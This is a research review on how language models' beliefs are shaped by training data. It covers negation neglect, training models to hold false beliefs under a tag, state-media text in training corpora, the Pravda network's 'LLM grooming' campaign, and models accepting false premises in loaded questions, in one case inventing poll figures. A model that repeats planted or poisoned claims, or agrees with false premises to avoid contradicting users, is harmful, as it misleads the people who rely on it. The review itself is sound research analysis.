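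In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, and the false ones are random. This matters for contested subjects, because if the same falsehood appeared in most documents, the comparison with memory would presumably mark it as true.

### How stable the signal is

The signal weakens when familiar facts are put in unfamiliar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, their probes separated true from false almost perfectly for the original simple statements, but did steadily worse as the wording became less predictable to the model. The same happened in all four model families they tested. Accuracy fell less on some topics than on others, and the amount of training text about a topic did not explain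 the difference.

A conversation can reverse how a model internally represents true and false answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated true from false answers, even when the prompt asked for the opposite of every answer. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which a chatbot talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The direction still separated true from false answers on basic science, but on questions related to the conversation it put the false answers where the true ones had been.

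The model had not written the script, so reading the chatbot's lines was enough to produce the effect. A science-fiction story presented openly as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, which fits the persona hypothesis. But the role changed the model's activity on one subject and not on basic science, so the model did not switch from a truthful persona to an untruthful one across all subjects.

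*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reported in September 2026 that models switch during pretraining between what is true and what sounds true. This switching is unlikely to be noise in the testing, because the saved versions of OLMo 3 that showed it scored steadily on ten ordinary datasets, and one further training step hardly changed the results. On a related arithmetic test, averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. The paper suggests that shallow and deeper ways of answering compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. If so, two models with nearly the same training could differ on whether they follow a popular misconception.

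### Documents that label a claim false

A model that kept track of sources perfectly could read a debunked story and learn only that it is false. In May 2026, researchers described a failure to do this, which they called negation neglect. They made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that told each story as true, then added several sentences before and after the text to warn that the story was fabricated.

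Before training on these documents, the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B went along with the claims in 2.5% of its answers to a wide range of questions. After training, it did so in 88.6%, close to the 92.4% for training on the same documents without warnings. When the model read the documents in its prompt, without being trained on them, it went along with the claims only 15.3% of the time. It could evidently use the warnings when they were in its prompt, but training did not link them to the claims.

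Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help. A correction that gave the true version, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the rate to 39.9%. Documents that put the denial into the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", lowered it to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. Labels that called a story fictional, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, failed in a smaller Qwen model, which still treated the claims as true more than 97% of the time.

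The model can learn such documents without accepting the claim. The researchers achieved this by adding 150 questions whose answers denied the claim or did not mention it. But when they removed these questions and kept training on the documents, the false answers soon came back.

These results seem to conflict with those for the made-up newspapers, whose names did affect what the model learned, possibly because the names helped predict what other documents said, while the warnings helped predict little else in the training text. Intensive training on a single claim also differs from pretraining, in which many other documents mention the same people and events. Models generally know that Harry Potter is fictional, but a long retelling of a false story under a short disclaimer is probably a poor way to teach a model that the story is false.

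### Beliefs tied to a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, made a model's false beliefs depend on a special tag. They wanted a model for safety tests that would treat any claim inside the tag as true. Their training documents covered many false facts, and each document was preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. They trained the model to predict the document but not the tag.

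They then put false facts that the model had never seen into the tag. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on such a fact, without mentioning the tag, in 9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86%. Before training, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" were also often prominent in the model's decoded internal activity just after it read a false fact in the tag. After training on tagged documents, these words almost disappeared.

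A model trained only on tagged documents also accepted false facts when there was no tag, at rates of 56% to 77% depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. To limit the false beliefs to tagged prompts, Sutradhar and Roger added documents with true facts in the tag and ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag. When they compared three learning rates, belief without the tag stayed at its original level only at the lowest.

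The tag probably works because it contains the false fact, so the model can predict the document without storing that fact in its weights. A short follow-up experiment in the research on negation neglect had a similar result. Researchers placed a paragraph describing the claim before each document but did not train the model to predict that paragraph, and the model learned none of the claim. A label such as "according to this newspaper" identifies the speaker but not the claim, so it may not give the same protection.

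It's also unclear how far models believe the tagged facts. The larger Qwen3.6-27B often acted on them, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the tag or the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the model was mostly following the tag.

### When a question's wording signals a side

On a polarised subject, each side has its own vocabulary and usually its own set of claims. This suggests that a loaded phrase in a question could lead a model to answer as that side's authors would, even if the training text as a whole favours the truth. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

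| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One side's wording and its false claims occur together in training text | Plausible, but none of these experiments measured it on a polarised subject |
| A model links a cue to a group of authors and applies the link to new claims | Tested on artificial data by Joshi and colleagues and Li and colleagues |
| The question alone helps predict whether the answer will be true | Tested in Alpaca, with modest accuracy |
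| False text before a question makes a true answer less likely | Tested in Llama 3 8B on one kind of fact |
| A partisan phrase makes a model answer from that side's documents | Not tested in these experiments |

The last step is hard to establish from a chatbot's answers alone. A false answer to a question in partisan wording might come from documents that use such wording, or the model might be agreeing with the views that the wording suggests the asker holds. To tell which, researchers could train a model on two invented accounts, each with its own vocabulary, and then swap the vocabularies. If the documents are responsible, the same phrase should then produce the opposite answer.

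## Missing accounts, state media and data voids in real coverage

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the conflicting documents themselves and knew how many supported each version. Real coverage is less orderly. Reference works give different founding years for the same bank. A government may script much of what its newspapers print about its leaders. Some rumours are so obscure that the only pages about them are those spreading them.

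### Facts with two published accounts

One website dates Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910 and another to 27 August. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected disagreements like this one to test whether models know both accounts. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions about roughly 400 disagreements.

The researchers searched among web pages that a common quality filter would remove from training data, because facts on such pages are less likely to be widely covered elsewhere. A language model compared pairs of pages and marked those that gave incompatible answers about the same thing. A second model turned each disagreement into questions, and a third searched the web for independent support for each answer. Three of the researchers then made the final check, keeping a question only if both answers had support from an authoritative source,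 such as Wikipedia.

The 32 models had to answer from memory, without searching. Their instructions were to give every value they recalled reputable sources reporting, to give just one if they knew only one, and to admit it if they knew none. Pan and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups:

- **Complete recall:** the answer gives both accounts and nothing wrong.
- **Partial recall:** it gives one account and nothing wrong.
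- **Failed recall:** it gives neither account, or it includes a wrong answer.

Here are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

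Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best but gave both accounts only about half the time. The leading models almost always gave at least one. Larger models did better, but between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, most of the failures that went away were replaced by partial answers. Different models also missed different accounts. Taking the best of the 32 answers to each question would give complete answers to 81.2% of the questions. For the other 206, no model gave both accounts.

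Some of the missing accounts are probably stored but hard to recall, like many of the rare facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering raised its complete recall by 14 points, but reasoning slightly lowered complete recall in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

I doubt that ElephantBench is mainly a test of rare facts. Its questions cover people as famous as Marilyn Monroe, and the best models fail on only 2–3% of them. The second account is more often the rare one. The scores may also slightly overstate how well the models do. Models presumably volunteer the second account less often to ordinary users, who don't ask for every account. The grading rules don't penalize extra values that a model mentions to explain its uncertainty, so a model could earn credit by guessing a second date.

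### How the amount of text on each account matters

Pan and colleagues counted how many other documents in their web corpus supported each account. They then fitted a regression to see how the two counts relate to the models' answers:

$$Y = a + b_1 M + b_2 L + \text{error}.$$

$Y$ is the share of models with a given outcome, such as complete recall, on a question. $M$ and $L$ measure the amount of text on the more common and the less common account, on a logarithmic scale and in standard deviations. Each $b$ therefore estimates what goes with one standard deviation more text on one account when the amount on the other stays the same. In percentage points, the estimates are:

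| One standard deviation more text on | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When there is more text on the common account, models fail less often, but the additional answers are all partial. The failure rate hardly changes with more text on the less common account, but more of the answers are complete instead of partial. This makes sense if a model that recalls anything usually recalls the common account, and has to learn the other one separately before it can mention both.

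These are associations, and the document counts come from one public corpus that may differ a lot from any developer's training data. Another possible explanation is that when many documents support an account, the disagreement is more likely to be well known, and biographers and encyclopedias are more likely to discuss it. A model could then learn both accounts from one page.

Some of the answers fit that explanation. Eighteen of the 32 models gave both dates for Mother Teresa's birth, typically explaining that she was baptized on the 27th and regarded that as her true birthday. Thirty gave both 50 million and 100 million as estimates of the deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic. But none gave both 1974 and 1976 as the founding year of Grameen Bank, and there may be no ready explanation for either year. Overall, the models gave both accounts 38.9% of the time when sources measured or estimated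 something in different ways, and 18.0% when sources simply reported different things.

A model trained on pages that each state one date may also learn to state only one. It could then store both dates and still give only the likelier one unless prompted to list them. Changing the sampling temperature from 1 to 0 moved complete recall by less than half a point in the four models that Pan and colleagues tested this way. This is unsurprising, since temperature affects which answer a model picks but does little to make it give two.

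### When leaving out an account is untruthful

By TruthfulQA's standard, an answer is untruthful only if it asserts something false, so a partial answer can be truthful. Whether a partial answer is truthful depends on why the sources disagree and how the model words its answer.

One source reported 78 votes in favour in the New Zealand parliament's first vote on same-sex marriage, and another reported 80. Pan and colleagues describe this as a case of a corrected tally. ElephantBench doesn't record which account is right, so a model that gives only the corrected number gets the same partial-recall score as one that gives only the mistaken number, even though the first omits only an old error and the second says something false. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their verified accounts may reflect errors in the sources.

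Leaving out an account is a bigger problem when the facts are unsettled. Pakistani officials gave two causes for the death of the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, a gunshot wound to the neck and a fractured skull. It would be true to answer that officials announced one of these, but a model that presents either as the established cause goes beyond what the conflicting announcements support and may well be wrong.

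An answer can also be false because it denies that sources disagree. Qwen3.5 4B, answering without reasoning, gave both 5 August and 4 August as reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death. With reasoning turned on, it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reports a different date, which is false even if 5 August is correct.

For these reasons, the 45% of Kimi K3's answers that were partial include some that are the best possible and some that are false, so the figure is not an error rate. Counting the false ones would require someone to settle each disagreement.

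### State-coordinated text in training data

An imbalance between accounts of a vote or a birthday can arise without planning, but a government that controls the press can create one deliberately. The text it produces may end up in training data even if it was meant for the country's own citizens. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of this, five of them about China.

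The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that closely followed central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. In the first study, they searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Among pairs just above the cut-off, two human checkers judged that 86% and 95% involved copying.

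About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The share rose to between 3.3% and 24.0% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber Chinese Wikipedia pages by 41 to 1. That ratio compares copied wording on any site with pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1, which seems the fairer comparison.

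Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. It gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated media. Depending on the model, they completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state-media phrases were very probably in the training data, though this doesn't show how they affected the models' other answers.

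### Training a model on scripted news

For the third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate versions of it on three kinds of Chinese documents: news that the government had scripted, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and general web text without state-coordinated wording. Each version then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers about China with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining, and picked the more favourable answer.

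All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China's government when the question was in Chinese, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer almost 80% of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on 64,000 general web documents answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

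The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that the scripting itself matters, not just the topic or the language. The effect also carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, but much less to languages that share few.

We can infer little about commercial models from the size of the effect, because the model was trained on the scripted news almost last. Tian and Rizoiu's work on false capitals showed that text from late in training can outweigh what a model learned earlier. The effect became smaller when Waight and colleagues used Chinese instead of English for the post-training, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

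### The same question in two languages

If state-coordinated text affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

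With a language model as the judge, Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in four models, and it was stronger in the larger model from each company:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The difference remained in the fifth study, which used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, most of them from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

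These audits do not establish why the answers differ. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to scripts. A model might also infer who is asking from the language of the question and adjust its tone.

The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language, so that one government's media policy could shape much of the text in that language. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the authorities in the local language than in English. In those with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight one in the opposite direction. If speakers of any language simply wrote more warmly about their own government, the effect should also appear in countries with a free press, such as Norway.

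However, press freedom correlates with other things, such as national wealth and how much text a language has online. Developers may also put less effort into post-training for some languages than for others. Waight and colleagues call the cross-national result correlational and base their argument on all six studies together. I find the argument fairly convincing for China, where an experiment supports it, but weaker for the other countries.

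### Newer models

Most of the models in the paper were out of use by the time Nature published it, so the researchers repeated several of the studies. *Model Audit* (2026), a page on the paper's companion website, gives results for nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

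The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one only 59% of the time. Its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's legal system, for example, as fundamentally fair and just. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the model is balanced, because comparing languages can't detect a slant that is present in both.

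The companion page *Cross-National Audit* (2026) repeats the comparison of 37 countries and finds the same relationship with press freedom. Both pages exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language, while the original paper kept them. This exclusion could affect the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third of the cross-national questions.

*Memorization Evidence* (2026) reports that newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. But the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could give longer answers, while the results for older models came from the original tests. Those changes may explain part of the increase.

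These effects can occur without a plan to influence AI. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that the researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past, but expect them to try in the future.

### Slant and falsehood

None of the six studies scored whether the answers were true. The first two examine what is in the training data, and the other four measure how favourable the answers are, so these four show a shift in stance. Some of the answers are probably also false. For example, most political scientists would reject one answer, that China is a democratic country.

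NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has measured falsehood and slant separately. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report its test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. Half of the claims were about Taiwan and half about events involving the West. Counting only prompts that an ordinary user might write, the results were:

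| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 24% | 33% |
| Answers with common phrases from Chinese propaganda | 7% | 18% |

In one case, Mistral's chatbot was asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, it said there was no credible evidence. In Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

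The gap between languages is proportionally larger for slant than for falsehood, so favourability scores may overstate how much more often people read false claims in Chinese. The falsehood gap is also less certain than it looks, because the 220 answers behind each percentage concern only ten claims, and two or three unusual claims could account for much of the gap. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated the false claims more often in English than in Mandarin. Because every claim favoured China, the test can't show whether chatbots are less truthful in Mandarin in general.

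In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested whether a favourable stance makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a world leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then asked how far the models agreed with false statements. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less, and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi Jinping and Emmanuel Macron whatever view it had been given.

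This shows that models can play a role that includes believing flattering claims, but the slant came from the prompt, so a slant from training data may not have the same effect.

In the first part of the same study, Chang and colleagues asked four models to rate six leaders without assigning the models a view. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi higher than the Western models did, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi. It also rated Xi and China higher in simplified Chinese than in English. A model's home country therefore doesn't determine its ratings, and the language of the question also affects them.

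The developer still affects how a model answers. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of their questions. Chang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, which suggests that its developer had trained or instructed it to avoid them. Such training or instructions don't easily explain why ChatGPT and Claude are kinder to the Chinese government in Chinese, since their American developers have no obvious reason to make them so.

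### The Pravda network

State media can dominate a subject by publishing so much about it. An unreliable source can also dominate a subject because nobody else has written about it. Researchers who study search engines call a subject with so little coverage a data void. Unlike the contested subjects in the earlier experiments, a data void may have no true account to compete with the false one.

Data voids are at the centre of a dispute about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It warned of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with false claims in the hope that they will enter training data or the search results that chatbots use.

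Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major outlets had already debunked, and five closely followed specific stories that only Pravda sites carried, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

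### Why one study found 33% and the other 5%

NewsGuard may have asked harder questions, but that can explain only part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticise its report for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, yet they reused five of those prompts, which produced 160 of their 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in their study came from these prompts, the rate would be only 13%, compared with the third that NewsGuard reported.

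Differences in how answers were coded may explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They say NewsGuard mixed such answers with ones that mentioned the claim but flagged it as disinformation. They also say NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, so it is hard to tell how much this raised NewsGuard's figure.

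Results can also depend heavily on which chatbots are tested. In NewsGuard's 2026 test of claims favouring China, the rate across both languages ranged from 13% for ChatGPT to 40% for DeepSeek. The companies also had about a month between the two studies to react to a widely reported problem.

The 5% figure is very uncertain. Apart from Gemini, the chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again, so 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 separate questions would. Each prompt accounts for 32 answers, or almost 8% of the total. Replacing one harmless prompt with one that fooled every chatbot would have more than doubled the figure.

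I wouldn't use either number to estimate how often people encounter Pravda's claims, because both studies started from claims already known to be false, which most people never ask about. The 33% is probably closer to a failure rate under difficult conditions. In the study that found 5%, four popular chatbots usually resisted a small set of such claims.

### Training data or live search

NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. both tested chatbots that can search the web while answering, so a false answer could come from the model's weights or from a page it retrieved. Neither study repeated the questions with search turned off, which would have helped to distinguish these two sources.

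A chatbot's citations can hint at where its answer came from. When DeepSeek told NewsGuard that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed the petition, it cited a May 2026 article from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The claim was so recent that it probably came from search. But Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers, so a link doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page.

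The distinction affects how worrying grooming is. A new web page can influence a searching chatbot as soon as a search engine lists it. To influence a model's weights, the page has to pass the developer's filters and appear in enough copies to be learned, and it has no effect until the next round of training. ElephantBench and the Llama experiment show what can happen without search, and the memorised phrases show that large amounts of state-coordinated text do reach commercial models. None of this shows that the Pravda network's text has reached any model's weights. That text is newer, and developers have had public warnings about it.

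### Do data voids explain the false answers?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. Chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all of them from Copilot. All 34 answered narrow prompts, 14 of them written by NewsGuard and 20 by the researchers. Prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. They reason that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

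I think the two explanations are compatible. Flooding the web should work best where there is nothing else to find, so a successful campaign might produce this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they consider it unlikely here because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but a person who asks about an invented laboratory gets the same answer whatever the network intended.

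NewsGuard's figures on Taiwan give the idea of data voids some further support. Lin and Blachez suggest that chatbots do worse on Taiwanese politics because international media seldom cover it:

| | Claims about the West | Claims about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 33% |
| Mandarin | 25% | 38% |

The increase is larger in English, as one would expect if English has the bigger gap in coverage. The term "data void" fits Mandarin less well. Taiwan's free press reports on its politics in Chinese, so reliable accounts exist, and the problem is more likely that mainland sources outnumber them. But with only five claims in each group, the difference could also come from the choice of claims.

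The Pravda study's evidence for data voids is mostly about which sites the chatbots cited, and much less about why they gave false answers. Of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites, only four used them to support a false claim. About 20 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, and about ten presented the Pravda version as one of several conflicting reports. Listing both accounts, as these last answers did and as ElephantBench rewards, can mislead when one of them has no credible source.

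This leaves 17 of the 21 false answers without a supporting Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made these answers up, because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave false answers to the same prompts. But the prompts closely followed the false claims, so several chatbots could give the same false answer without sharing any source, just by agreeing with the claim in the prompt.

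## Questions that take a falsehood for granted

Rewording a question usually has little effect on how well models answer, as long as the new wording doesn't slant the question. Calderon and colleagues wrote each WikiProfile question twice, once in words close to the Wikipedia article and once in more natural words. They compared the two versions in 104 tests, covering 13 models and four pairs of question types, with thinking on and off. After they corrected for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference.

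Pan and colleagues made a bigger change to the questions in ElephantBench, using descriptions in place of names. One form of a question names Mother Teresa, and the other describes an Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight leading models, the rate of complete answers differed between the two forms by only 0.65 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31). Four models did better with names and four with descriptions.

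These are averages, and a neutral change in wording can still alter a particular answer. Llama 2, for example, named Isaac Barrow's field when completing a sentence but not when answering a question. Such changes seem to go in both directions and roughly cancel out, whereas wording that assumes a falsehood pushes answers in one direction.

### Presupposition and accommodation

Suppose Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses this example to introduce presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted without asserting them. France has no king, but Peter's question takes for granted that it does. Mary can point out the mistake. If she answers "65" instead, Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Linguists use the term "accommodation" for going along with a presupposition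 in this way.

Certain words, such as "find out" and "again", introduce presuppositions. "Did Thomas find out that Anna skipped school?" presupposes that she skipped it, because people can find out only what is true. "Did Anna skip school again?" presupposes that she had done so before. Negating a sentence usually preserves its presupposition, so "Thomas didn't find out that Anna skipped school" still implies that she did. For the same reason, "yes" and "no" are both bad answers to a question with a false presupposition, because they leave the falsehood uncorrected.

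Accepting a speaker's assumption is often sensible. If a colleague says she has to take her dog to the vet, few people would ask whether she has a dog. They would be more likely to question a penguin, as Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a model that checks presuppositions poorly does worse on ordinary questions.

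Accommodation causes more trouble in politics. The AfD, Germany's far-right party, wants permanent border controls between EU countries. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether voters resented the fact that the AfD opposes these controls. Llama replied that many voters seemed to be angry because the AfD was against the controls.

### How the falsehood gets into the answer

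To avoid this mistake, a model has to do four things:

1. Pick out the claim about the AfD, even though the question is about voters.
2. Compare the claim with what it has stored about the party.
3. Trust its stored knowledge over the prompt.
4. Correct the claim instead of just answering the question.

A model may not perform these steps separately, but a failure at any of them leaves the falsehood uncorrected. Sparse coverage makes the comparison harder, because the model may have stored nothing about the claim or may fail to recall it. Contested coverage could make the comparison inconclusive, because some of the training text supports the claim. The other two steps can fail even on well-documented facts.

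A model that goes along with a falsehood may also have to invent details to support it. One model was asked whether voters regretted that the CDU/CSU, Germany's main centre-right bloc, wanted the EU to levy its own taxes. It replied that 54% regretted it, 23% supported the party's position and 22% didn't know enough about it. The CDU/CSU did not hold that position, so it is very unlikely that the model had a poll or any other coverage of it to draw on.

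Jung and Gonen's results with invented terms fit this account. Most models did much worse when asked what a term means, which presupposes that the thing exists, than when asked whether the thing exists.

Pretraining probably encourages models to accept a question's assumptions, because people who answer a question in writing usually share its assumptions, and those assumptions are true more often than not. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false presupposition, and the models it tested answered these as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model directly whether a question's assumptions were sound helped only a little. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored sound questions 0.93 and the others 0.84.

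### Direct and loaded questions about German parties

Lachenmaier and colleagues compared language models' knowledge of a fact with their responses to questions that presuppose the opposite. The facts came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that helps German voters compare their views with the parties' positions. Before the 2024 European elections, the parties stated whether they agreed with 38 claims about policies, such as abolishing the euro. The policies are controversial, but the parties' positions are on record, so coverage of those positions is not necessarily contested.

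The study covered four parties: Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU and the AfD. For each position, it used two direct questions, one asking whether a true claim about the party was true and the other asking whether the opposite claim was true. It also used six loaded questions that presupposed the false claim, with verbs such as "notice", "discover" and "regret". This gave 294 direct and 882 loaded questions, all in German.

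Three models released in 2024 answered every question three times. Seven people then sorted the answers to the loaded questions. An answer counted as a rejection if it disputed the claim, gave the party's real position or said that the model didn't know. It counted as imprecise if the readers couldn't tell whether the model had accepted the claim. These are the results:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
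|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct questions** | | | |
| Confirmed the true claim | 89.5% | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Denied the false claim | 63.6% | 50.2% | 43.1% |
| **Loaded questions** | | | |
| Rejected the false claim | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Gave an imprecise answer | 20.5% | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Went along with the false claim | 41.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |

The two rows about denying and rejecting the false claim show the effect of a loaded question most clearly. Both cover the same falsehoods, but the models did 25 to 33 points worse when the question took the falsehood for granted than when asked whether it was true.

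The answers also varied between attempts. When asked the same loaded question three times, GPT-4o gave answers that fell into more than one category 39% of the time, and Llama did so 77% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will reliably resist a loaded question.

### Weak knowledge makes loaded wording more effective

To measure how well a model knew each position, Lachenmaier and colleagues counted its correct answers to the two direct questions, out of six attempts. They called its belief false if it got none or one right, weak for two or three, moderate for four or five, and strong for all six. They then checked how it handled the loaded questions about the same position. For GPT-4o the results were:

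| GPT-4o's belief (direct answers right) | Went along in all three answers | Rejected in all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| False (0–1) | 85.4% | 0% |
| Weak (2–3) | 40.6% | 6.3% |
| Moderate (4–5) | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| Strong (6) | 8.3% | 52.7% |

An appendix to the paper swaps the totals for weak and moderate belief. The figures here match the paper's main text and its results for each party.

This is the most direct evidence that loaded wording and weak knowledge reinforce each other. GPT-4o almost never accepted a falsehood three times in a row when it knew the party's position well, but did so in 31–41% of cases when its knowledge was patchy. Even with a moderate belief, where it had answered most of the direct questions correctly, GPT-4o consistently rejected the falsehood only 9% of the time.

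The row for false beliefs is the least certain. Its percentages are consistent with a group of only 48 questions, which would be eight positions, since each position appears in six loaded questions. Not every model showed the pattern, either. Mistral's most common result was to accept the falsehood all three times, whatever its belief. Llama did somewhat better on positions it seemed to know, but its direct answers were barely more accurate than a coin toss, so many positions presumably ended up in their groups by chance.

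The study also didn't examine training text. Some of the weak beliefs may come from sparse coverage and others from poor recall. The models were also released in April and May 2024, shortly before the June election, and may have been trained before the parties published these positions. That could explain some of the wrong direct answers, but it is a weak justification for accepting the false assumptions in the loaded questions, since admitting ignorance counted as rejecting them.

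### Missing knowledge or reluctance to disagree

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because on positions where GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it still failed to reject the falsehood every time in 47% of cases.

Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people, who often avoid contradicting each other because a correction can embarrass the person who made the mistake. Linguists call this saving face. If models have learned to do this, they should be better at confirming true claims than at denying false ones. GPT-4o was indeed 26 points more accurate when the right answer was "yes", and Mistral was 37 points more accurate.

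However, a bias toward "yes" would produce the same gap. A question that begins "Is it true that" reveals little about what the asker believes, so a denial shouldn't embarrass anyone much. The gap therefore shows a preference for agreeing but doesn't explain it. Llama had almost no gap and still rejected only a fifth of the loaded falsehoods. Its main problems seem to have been missing knowledge and vague answers.

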